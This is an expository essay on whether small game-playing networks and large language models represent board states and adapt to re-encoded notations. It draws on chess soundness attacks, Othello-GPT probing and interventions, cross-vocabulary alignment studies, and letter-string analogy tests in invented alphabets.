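Their strongest adversary plays White and looks one move ahead. Suppose the game so far is s. For each legal move a, the adversary computes

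f(a) = max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

where M is the probability that the network assigns to a reply. It then plays the move with the highest f, the one after which some illegal reply looks most attractive to the network. Each game began with ten moves from the network's own training data, and Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attack from 1,000 such openings.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The networks trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games did best. The adversary drew an illegal reply from one of them in just over 38% of games, compared with 97% or more for every network trained on random legal games. This gap is surprising at first, because random games cover a much wider range of positions.

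Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the networks trained on human games seemed sound because their moves kept leading to familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal moves. The adversary succeeded against the same network in 67% of games after 10 random moves by each side, 79% after 20 and 86% after 30. Even an opponent that played random legal moves got an illegal reply in about half of the games after the longest openings, up from 11% after familiar ones.

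Tokenization cannot explain these failures. The networks take moves as input in the UCI format, and their tokenizer gives every square its own token, so `e2e4` always becomes the same two tokens. The encoding was as familiar as possible, and only the games were unusual. This supports the view that these small networks learned rules that hold best near their training data. Some also became unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, although the rules of chess do not change at that point.

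The results do not transfer directly to large language models. The networks had 86 million parameters, had to answer immediately, and had to work out the board from a list of moves, which is harder than reading it from FEN. Soundness is also a strict standard, because a player who makes an illegal move once in 500 moves has about a one-in-eight chance of making at least one over 70 moves.

### Comparing boards by the moves they allow

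Researchers can also use legal moves to measure how well a model tracks a position, without access to its internal activity. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of a game and asked it to write the resulting position in FEN. They then compared the legal moves on GPT-4o's board with those on the true one.

The rook endgame from the first section shows why comparing legal moves is useful. White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1. If a model puts the rook on e1 instead, it has 62 of the 64 squares right, or 97%, and its FEN string differs from the correct one by two characters. White has 17 legal moves on the true board, 12 with the rook and five with the king. The model's board also allows 17, but its rook moves all start from the wrong square. Only the five king moves are legal on both boards, so the boards agree on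 29% of their moves.

Harang and colleagues look more than one move ahead. They play random sequences of legal moves from the model's board and calculate what share of these sequences would also be legal from the true board. A second score starts from the true board instead, to catch legal moves that the model's board rules out. Small errors compound, so if 90% of moves at each step are legal on both boards, only 66% of four-move sequences are.

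The test used 10,000 real games, cut off after between 5 and 50 moves. For the shortest games, about 60% of four-move sequences from GPT-4o's board were legal on the true board, compared with about 1.5% for the longest. If every move in a sequence were equally likely to be legal, these figures would mean a chance of 88% per move for the shortest games and 35% for the longest. GPT-4o was still tracking something about the position, since fewer than one in a thousand sequences from random boards were legal on the true board after five moves.

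This method tests whether a model can keep track of the position more than whether it knows the rules. A model could know every rule and still lose track of a piece in a long game. Harang and colleagues also point out that a bad reconstruction does not prove that the model has lost track, because it may have made the mistake when writing the answer. Such mistakes are plausible with FEN, since the smaller model that Kim and colleagues tested wrote boards far less accurately in FEN than as grids.

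## Othello networks trained on two sets of move names

Outside researchers cannot see GPT-4o's training data or internal activity, so they can't check which notations it was trained on or whether it represents a board internally. Small networks trained on a single board game avoid both problems, because the researchers choose every training game and can read all of the network's activity. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one such network on Othello games written in two vocabularies, which use different names for the same squares. Their experiment builds on earlier work that began with chess.

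### From chess notation to Othello

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) used only move notation to test whether a network tracks the board. They trained a network on up to 200,000 chess games in the UCI format, with one token for each square. A move such as `f1b5` is two tokens, so a tester can give the network a game followed by `f1` and see which destination it predicts. If a White bishop stands on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, where White has a pawn, it has probably lost track of the pawn.

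After training on 15,000 games, the network predicted a legal destination 74.0% of the time, and after 200,000 games, 97.7%. The notation also affected how quickly it learned. When Toshniwal and colleagues added the letter of the moving piece to about a quarter of the moves in the smaller training set, the share of legal destinations rose from 74.0% to 88.4%. It rose even though anyone who follows the game from the start can work these letters out, and the test games did not include them.

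In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for the board inside the network, which Toshniwal and colleagues had not done. They used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

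Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT, which has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, they left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves and trained another network on the rest. The second network's error rate was 0.02%.

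### Reading the board and changing it

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers. A linear probe for one square has three lists of 512 weights, one for each possible state of the square. It multiplies the layer's numbers by the weights in each list, adds up the products for each list, and picks the state with the highest total. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the board, then test the probe on new games. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

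Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This result did not convince the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she argues that a powerful probe might itself compute the board from a compressed list of moves.

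Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones. If the network stores +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, finding a disc's colour means multiplying that number by another that records whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it can only add up weighted inputs. The first linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled discs by colour, while the network represented them by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

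The 53% baseline is too easy to beat, since a probe could do much better just by detecting which squares the players have used. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello-GPT's probes with guesses based on who played on each square and when, ignoring later colour changes. The evidence that the model represents a board is strongest when the probes use Nanda's labels.

To test whether the network uses its internal board to choose moves, researchers alter that board. Suppose Black has opened on E3 and White is to move:

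```
    C D E F
2 | . . . .
3 | . . B .
4 | . B B .
5 | . W B .
6 | . . . .
```

White can play D3, F3 or F5, each of which traps one black disc against the white disc on D5. The researchers now change the network's internal record of E4 from black to white. Nanda and colleagues do this by adding the probe's weights for the new content to the activity at every layer:

x′ = x + c·v

Here x is the original activity, v is the list of weights for "E4 belongs to the player about to move", and c sets the strength of the change. The input still contains only Black's move to E3. But if the network's predictions depend on its internal board, it should now predict the legal moves on the altered board, which are C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5, and stop predicting F3.

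Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests, counting as errors both the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal ones that it missed. Judged against the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, including on boards that no legal game can produce, like the altered one above, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards were not in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for them.

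The network does not always seem to need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move, it sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read every square correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Changing the internal board still changed the late moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network may use both the board and simpler clues.

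### Many small rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many small rules in Othello-GPT, each covering a few squares. The network seems to use these rules to work out the current board, instead of playing through the moves in order and turning over discs after each one, as a programmer would. In one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the network is more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is often right, because a move to A4 may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. When it is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

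Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and Lin and colleagues found that neurons in three of the later layers detect 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single short procedure.

Mitchell takes this as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a world model in the full sense. The rules are tied to particular squares, so they would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board, and a large enough collection of them could work well on ordinary games but fail on unusual ones. If large language models also rely on such collections, some of their failures in unfamiliar situations may come from gaps in the rules.

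Readers of Lin and colleagues' post replied that a network like this could hardly work any other way. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it cannot play through the moves one at a time. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is only complete in the late layers, too late for the layers that work out the new one to use it. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel. The steps of an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once.

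The network's representation of the board is also more orderly than we would expect from a collection of separate rules. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that reads the board by combining one set of numbers for the squares with another for their contents. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as 64 separate linear probes. Using the probe to change the represented board also changed the network's moves, with almost no errors. This only partly answers the objection, because a network could still use a collection of separate rules to compute an orderly board.

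The objection is about how the network works out the board. The definition used here requires the network's moves to depend on the board, which the interventions show, but it does not require a short procedure for working out the board. The chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, that chess masters remember also seem to be tied to particular squares, and people don't generally take that as proof that masters have no model of the game.

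Mitchell's worry about unusual games is harder to dismiss. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The network sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random games treated identical boards much more consistently. Yet Li, Hopkins and colleagues, using their more powerful probe, could read the board from a network trained on championship games with about 90% accuracy. So being able to read the board fairly well with a probe doesn't guarantee that the network will play reliably in unusual games. The championship collection also had only about 140,000 games, so the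 network's errors may have come from too little data as well as too little variety.

### The same game with the squares renamed

Chawla and colleagues created a second game, Iago, that differs from Othello only in which square each token refers to. The board, the rules and the set of 64 tokens are the same. For example, the token for C4 in Othello might stand for G7 in Iago. Anyone with the list of substitutions can translate a game from either vocabulary into the other.

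They trained one network on 20 million games in each vocabulary. It had the same size and design as Othello-GPT. They measured its predictions with a score called alpha:

alpha = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the correct set of probabilities, Q is the network's, and U gives every possible move the same probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0.

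Suppose four of the 65 possible moves (64 squares and a pass) are legal. The training games are random, so the correct probability of each legal move is 25%. A network that gives each legal move 20% scores 0.92. One that gives each legal move 0.1% scores about −1, because it puts the remaining 99.6% on illegal moves.

The network trained on both vocabularies scored 0.992 on ordinary Othello and 0.991 on Iago. Networks trained on only one vocabulary scored 0.995 and 0.994, so learning both lowered accuracy only slightly.

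Chawla and colleagues then trained separate linear probes for the two vocabularies. Each probe's weights for one square and one content, such as "C4 is empty", can be pictured as an arrow in 512-dimensional space. With 64 squares and three possible contents, each vocabulary has 192 arrows. The researchers compared matching arrows from the two vocabularies by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.03, no higher than for randomly shuffled arrows, so a probe for one vocabulary does not help read the board in the other.

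The two sets of arrows could still form the same pattern, turned to a different angle. Procrustes alignment tests this by rotating or reflecting one whole set to bring it as close as possible to the other, without stretching it or moving any arrow relative to the rest. After alignment, the average similarity rose to 0.98.

A space with 512 dimensions allows so many rotations that even unrelated arrows can be brought fairly close together. Random sets of arrows reached 0.68 after alignment. The 0.98 is well above this baseline, so the angles between the arrows must be nearly the same in both vocabularies. For example, the angle between the arrows for "C4 is empty" and "C5 is empty" is nearly the same in Othello and Iago.

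Chawla and colleagues also changed the rules while keeping the move names. In one variant, a move turns over only the two outermost trapped discs. The arrows for this game and ordinary Othello had a similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, before any alignment. In a more distant variant, where players remove trapped discs from the board, the similarity to ordinary Othello was about 0.67. The arrows therefore pointed in almost the same directions for Othello and the first variant despite their different rules, whereas giving the same game different move names had made the directions unrelated.

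### Turning one board into the other

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the network can use a rotated board, which matching arrows alone do not show. They gave the network the same games in both vocabularies, recorded its activity, and calculated the single rotation that brought the Othello activity closest to the Iago activity. They then gave it new games in ordinary Othello, applied the rotation at one layer, and ran the remaining layers on the result. If the two boards have the same form, the network should predict the right moves under their Iago names.

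The rotation worked almost perfectly when Chawla and colleagues applied it at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth and last layer, the predictions were good at the start of a game but got worse as the game went on. They explain that no layers remain after the eighth to continue the calculation in the new vocabulary, so the rotation can only relabel the output.

Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. With four legal moves, that corresponds to giving each of them a probability of about one in 200,000. The score was this low because the network read an ordinary game of Othello and confidently predicted moves under their ordinary names, while the researchers scored its predictions using the Iago names. The score shows how completely the two vocabularies differ in which token is right. It doesn't show that the network failed to understand the game, or how well a network trained on one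 vocabulary would read the other.

The researchers also needed pairs of matching games to calculate the rotation. Nothing in the results suggests that the network can apply the rotation itself or translate a game from one vocabulary into the other. Two separate networks, each trained on one vocabulary, might also end up with boards that match after a rotation. The 0.98 therefore shows that the two boards have the same form, but not that the network learned one board and used it for both games.

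### Anchor tokens

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) tested more directly whether a network uses one board for two vocabularies. They were interested in how language models learn several human languages, so they called the vocabularies languages and gave each one its own tokens. In an "atomic" language, each move is one token. In a "split" language, a move is one to three tokens. In a "compositional" language, a move is a column token followed by a row token.

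The researchers translated each of 20 million games into one of the languages, chosen at random, and trained the network on the mixture. They then trained a probe to read the board from games in one language and tested it, unchanged, on games in another. If the network represents the board the same way in both languages, the probe should still work.

Hua and colleagues also varied the number of anchor tokens, which mean the same move in both languages. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probe read correctly in the second language.

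| Languages | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two atomic | 53 | 82 | 97 | 97 |
| Atomic and split | 47 | 47 | 73 | 97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 51 | 59 | 67 | 97 |

Without anchors, the probe did no better in the second language than one that always predicts "empty". The network still represented the board in that language, since in a network of this kind a probe trained and tested on the same language classified about 96% of squares correctly. With four anchors, the probe worked as well in the second language as in the first, even though the other 60 or so moves had different names.

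Interventions gave the same result. In a network whose representations of the two languages were not aligned, using the other language's probe to change the represented board left 2.75 errors on average, about as many as with no intervention. The average was 0.20 in a network with aligned representations, compared with 0.19 when using the correct language's probe.

Two languages can align without sharing any tokens directly. Hua and colleagues trained a network on three languages, where the first shared four tokens with the second and four with the third, but the second and third shared none. A probe trained on one of the latter two and tested on the other still read 97% of squares correctly. When they trained networks on 20 or 100 languages with no shared tokens, some groups of languages still aligned, but never all of them.

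### When learning carries over

Hua and colleagues tested whether what a network learns in one language helps it in the other, as one might expect if both languages lead to the same internal board. They first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement, and then trained them on a wider range of games in only one language. Without anchors, the network got better only in that language. With eight anchors, the internal boards for the two languages lined up well, but the network's accuracy in the second language fell.

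Learning carried over between languages when the network read games in either one but always answered in a shared third vocabulary. With two atomic languages, training on one improved performance on the other just as much. The benefit was somewhat smaller for the split and compositional languages.

A likely reason is that the network has to learn both to read the moves and to turn the board into an answer. If each language has its own output tokens, practice can improve the answers in one without affecting the other, whereas an improvement with shared output tokens applies to both. This may help explain why training Qwen3-8B on chess boards drawn as grids also improved its moves from FEN, as described in the first section, since the answer was a chess move in both cases.

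A network can therefore use a single representation of the board for two notations and still fail to apply what it learned in one to the other. Poor transfer between notations does not prove that the network has separate representations of the board, let alone that it has none for one of the notations.

### Two boards of the same form

The two studies' measurements agree, although their conclusions seem to differ. Chawla and colleagues conclude that their network learned the same structure for both vocabularies, and Hua and colleagues conclude that networks need anchors to share one. In both studies, without a bridge between the vocabularies, a probe for one is useless for the other. Chawla and colleagues then allowed a rotation and found that the boards matched. Hua and colleagues tested their probes without a rotation, so their two unaligned boards might also have matched after one.

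In the equation from the first section, g is a simple function that turns the network's activity into a description of the board. The same g works for both vocabularies if they share one board representation, but each vocabulary needs its own g if the two representations match only after a rotation. So if a probe trained on one notation fails on another, the network may still represent the board in the second notation, but in a rotated form.

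The difference also matters for the network's later layers. They can use a shared board in the same way however the moves were written. But if the network has two boards at different angles, a layer that has learned to respond to a pattern in one will not automatically respond to the same pattern in the other.

A network trained only on ordinary Othello has an internal board that probes can read, and changing that board changes the network's moves. Given a game written in Iago's vocabulary, the network would map each token to the wrong square, and the moves would soon be illegal on its board. Its training included no information about what the new names mean. A person who had played Othello for years would also fail until they were given the list of names or worked it out from many games. A network could therefore fail after re-encoding and still have a board that drives its moves, as the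 narrow-coverage explanation holds.

### From small networks to language models

This shows that narrow coverage can produce such a failure, but not that it caused the failures of large language models on rotated or random chess boards. Those positions were written in FEN, which the models had certainly seen in training, so the failures did not come from having no way to interpret the notation. A tester can also explain a new notation to a language model in the prompt, but not to Othello-GPT, because its only tokens are moves.

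Large models probably have many more links between notations than these small networks did. Chess books and websites often give the same game in several forms, and a square such as d1 has the same name in UCI moves, algebraic moves and ordinary prose. But FEN does not name the squares its pieces stand on, so a model has to link it to the other notations differently. Four anchors out of 64 moves were enough for Hua and colleagues' networks, but nobody has shown how many a language model needs when its notations differ this much and chess is only a small part of its training.

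The experiments were narrow. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, with one design and equal numbers of games in the two vocabularies, whereas a language model's training data may contain one notation millions of times and another rarely. Hua and colleagues' languages had fewer than 180 tokens each, and natural languages rarely match word for word.

According to Chawla and colleagues, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board representation in other network designs too, but those networks also learned from Othello games. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as support for the view that large language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of its own small world, but points out that a system can reason well with one model and still lack a way to acquire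 another. To find out whether language models can learn a new encoding from a few lines of explanation, researchers have to test them on one.

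## Letter puzzles in invented alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because the example replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles, called letter-string analogies, to study how people see that two situations are alike. The puzzles have no single correct answer, since ijd also fits the example if the rule is to replace the last letter with d, but people largely agree on which answer is best.

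A tester can change the encoding of such a puzzle by inventing an alphabet and printing it above the question. The solver then has a complete key. Here is one alphabet that researchers have used, written without spaces:

`xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse`

Suppose `b f z t` changes to `b f z n`. What does `p d i c` change to? In this list, n comes straight after t and s comes straight after c, so the answer is `p d i s`. The table shows the same puzzle with each letter replaced by its position in the list, and then by the letter at that position in the ordinary alphabet.

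| | Example | To change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented alphabet | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c | p d i s |
| Places in the list | 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10 | 21 22 23 24 | 21 22 23 25 |
| Ordinary alphabet | f g h i → f g h j | u v w x | u v w y |

Every puzzle in the invented alphabet has an equivalent in the ordinary alphabet, like this one, so the change is a re-encoding as long as the solver can see the list. But the re-encoding isn't neutral, because the letters keep their old associations, and a solver who reads b has to resist thinking of c.

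### GPT-3 and the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 students on letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. In some puzzles the last letter moved forward in the alphabet or the first letter moved back. In others the solver had to add a letter, delete a repeated one, correct a wrong one or sort the string. GPT-3 beat the average student on most kinds of puzzle, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

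But runs of letters in alphabetical order are common in the text that GPT-3 learned from. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that the tests could not establish a general ability. They shuffled the alphabet and also tried rules that skip a letter, and GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every kind of puzzle.

Melanie Mitchell, whose doubts about Othello-GPT came up in the previous section, worked with Martha Lewis to pursue the same objection. Mitchell and Keith Holyoak had disagreed over these puzzles before. Burns and Holyoak (1994) used them to answer her criticisms of ACME, an early computer program for finding analogies.

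### Moving a few letters at a time

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, making seven alphabets for each number of moved letters. They also made two alphabets out of ten symbols that are not letters. They wrote 420 puzzles for each of these four numbers, another 420 for the ordinary alphabet and 40 for the symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered all of them. They also recruited 136 people online, who each answered 14 puzzles, giving between 268 and 384 usable human answers for each kind of alphabet.

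Across all the alphabets, people gave the expected answer 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet. The models did worse when the letters were reordered, and much worse still when the alphabet was made of symbols. The averages only partly reflect this drop, because symbol puzzles made up only 2% of the models' answers, compared with 14% of people's.

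The models might have failed because they did not understand the new alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell added a comprehension check. They gave a model the alphabet and one letter, and asked which letter came next or which came before. The table shows the percentage of right answers for pairs in which at least one letter had moved, and for the symbols. GPT-3 was no longer available when they asked which letter came before.

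| Question and model | 2 moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next: GPT-3 | 82 | 76 | 85 | 84 | 100 |
| Next: GPT-3.5 | 89 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Next: GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Before: GPT-3.5 | 49 | 72 | 92 | 87 | 94 |
| Before: GPT-4 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-3.5 did worst when only two letters had moved. It may have answered from the ordinary alphabet, which the reordered one still closely resembled. GPT-4 made hardly any mistakes, but it also lost accuracy on the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked the general ability that Webb and colleagues had attributed to them.

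A new alphabet left people's performance unaffected only while the puzzles were easy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) went on to test 263 people, some of them on harder puzzles in which, for example, the second string runs backwards or has every letter doubled. With one such complication, people's accuracy dropped to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%, and people did substantially worse with symbols than with letters. The published version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, limits the conclusion about machines to the GPT family.

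### Is it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models could reason by analogy but could not count. In their view, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the unfamiliar alphabet, and language models are known to be bad at this. They asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, using distances from −2 to 2, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. Random guessing within that range would be right about 20% of the time.

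Webb and colleagues then gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It often wrote a short program to look up the letters' places, though nobody had told it to use code for this. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people they tested. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the puzzles, and the code-running version solved 22.5% when told not to run any code, so the improvement came from the code. Reasoning in writing also helped GPT-4, but it still did worse than people.

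In a preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) list the errors that GPT-4 made with code on each kind of puzzle. It had ten puzzles of each kind in which neighbouring letters mattered, and ten in which the rule skipped a letter. Subtracting the errors gives the number it solved:

| Kind of puzzle | Neighbouring letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Add a letter at the end | 10 | 1 |
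| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The single success in the top row supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 used code to measure the gap in the example when it solved the puzzle, but in the nine failures in that row it did not, and wrongly assumed that the letters were neighbours. One success is weak evidence, but it came from the same model on the same kind of puzzle as the failures.

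Code did not help with the puzzles in the last two rows. Lewis and Mitchell point out that turning letters into numbers is less useful for these puzzles. Many of the wrong answers, including 16 of the 20 on correcting a letter, also followed a different rule that fitted the example. Suppose `b f g h i` changes to `e f g h i` in the ordinary alphabet. The expected rule is to repair the sequence, but "replace the first letter with e" fits too. About 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined were of this type. Low scores on these puzzles therefore partly reflect a preference for a different rule that also fits the example.

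Lewis and Mitchell mainly object that the puzzles do not require counting. A solver can see that n follows t in an invented alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. Lewis and Mitchell add that Hofstadter meant the puzzles to involve no arithmetic. Their objection works well for rules about neighbouring letters, which their own simple puzzles used. It is less convincing for Hodel and West's rules that skip a letter, because the solver has to count at least to two.

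Webb and colleagues accept that people do not need a program to count the items in a list, but they argue that people also turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones, much as someone might draw the magic square to play number scrabble. The program only translated the letters into numbers, so GPT-4 still had to find the rule and apply it. On the puzzles it could solve only with code, GPT-4 had the idea of the rule but had trouble converting the new encoding into something it could work with, which fits the narrow-coverage explanation.

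### Two checks with opposite results

When tested on whether it understood an unfamiliar alphabet, GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly but could hardly ever say how far apart two letters were. A model can probably name the next letter by finding the given letter in the list and copying whatever follows it, but to say how far apart two letters are, it has to compare their positions. The puzzles also require a comparison, because the solver must notice that n follows t in the list without being asked about either letter. Lewis and Mitchell's check therefore showed that GPT-4 could read the list, but not that it could do everything with the list that a puzzle requires.

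*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, more demanding test that compared 62 adults, 41 children aged seven to nine and four language models. Each attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in Greek letters and five in an invented list of symbols, with the same rules each time. The table gives the percentage solved.

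| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did about as well as the children or better in Latin, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models for the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. Llama did well on this check in Latin and Greek but not with symbols, and its puzzle scores followed the same pattern. Claude did well on the check in all three alphabets, yet its puzzle score fell from 68% to 46%. Difficulty in looking up letters may therefore explain Llama's failures but not Claude's.

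Unfamiliar symbols alone do not seem to cause much trouble. In both Greek and the symbol list, the same models could apply rules that only repeat letters, which do not depend on the order of the list. Lewis and Mitchell found something similar with puzzles in which the solver fills an empty cell in a grid of digits. When they replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the grids that depend on numerical order, GPT-4's score fell only from 81% to 79%, and people's fell from 72% to 70%.

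*Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It describes parts of a language model's early layers that convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other. Later layers continue the pattern in those variables and then retrieve the token that the next variable stands for. Such a model can continue a pattern of repeated items whatever the items are, but to use the order of a new alphabet, it also has to get that order from the list.

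Counting cannot explain every failure. In the original grids, the empty cell was always last. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random place, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the empty cell in all nine trial grids. It may have relied on the empty cell coming last, since a language model's usual task is to continue a text from its end.

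The comparison with humans is also uneven because people had time to work through each puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell expected them to need 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles, or about two minutes each, with the alphabet in front of them. The models had to answer at once, and Stevenson and colleagues limited them to ten tokens. Lewis and Mitchell defend requiring an immediate answer because the original claim was about GPT-3's ability to solve new problems without help. This is a fair test of that claim but a worse test of whether a model could use the new alphabet at all, just as five seconds was too short for a chess master to show everything they knew.

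### Adding in base 9

Lewis and Mitchell took the idea of a comprehension check from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues paired 11 familiar tasks with versions under changed assumptions. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f<sub>w</sub> that turns a question into an answer, where w is the set of assumed conditions. They call w a "world model", meaning the rules of the task rather than a representation inside the network.

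One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit above 8. In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the solver writes 4, carries 1 and gets 84. The rules of addition are the same and only the notation differs, so the task is a re-encoding.

GPT-4 got all 1,000 sums right in base 10 and 23.4% right in base 9. To check whether it understood base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it for the next whole number after a given one (after 18 comes 20, for example), and it was right 90% of the time. They concluded that GPT-4 relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

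Scores in the other bases suggest that training coverage mattered. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11. If closeness to base 10 mattered most, bases 9 and 11 should have been the easiest.

When GPT-4 could reason in writing, worked examples raised its accuracy on base 9 sums from 38.6% with no examples to 88.4% with 16. In base 8 it reached 99.9%. Sixteen sums are far too few to teach addition from nothing, so GPT-4 must have been applying what it already knew to the new notation. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in base 9 and that further examples were helping less and less. Still, a few examples recovered most of the lost accuracy, as practice with a grid of letters did for the chess player.

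Wu and colleagues got a different result in chess, where they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. With written reasoning, GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess and 53.6% after the swap, where guessing would score 50%. It named the new starting squares without a mistake, though the prompt had told it about the swap. The swap changed the position but not the notation, so an unfamiliar encoding cannot be the cause of the drop. GPT-4 seems to have judged openings largely by how familiar they were, without tracking the pieces from their new squares.

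Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suppose that people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time. The results from the letter puzzles support this for simple cases.

### Reasoning models

These language models are all old now, and nobody seems to have published results on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles for a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If counting was the main obstacle, a reasoning model should do far better, because it could write out each letter's position. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) describes a suitable experiment on other abstract puzzles, in which the researchers varied how long OpenAI's o3 could reason and whether it could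 run Python code.

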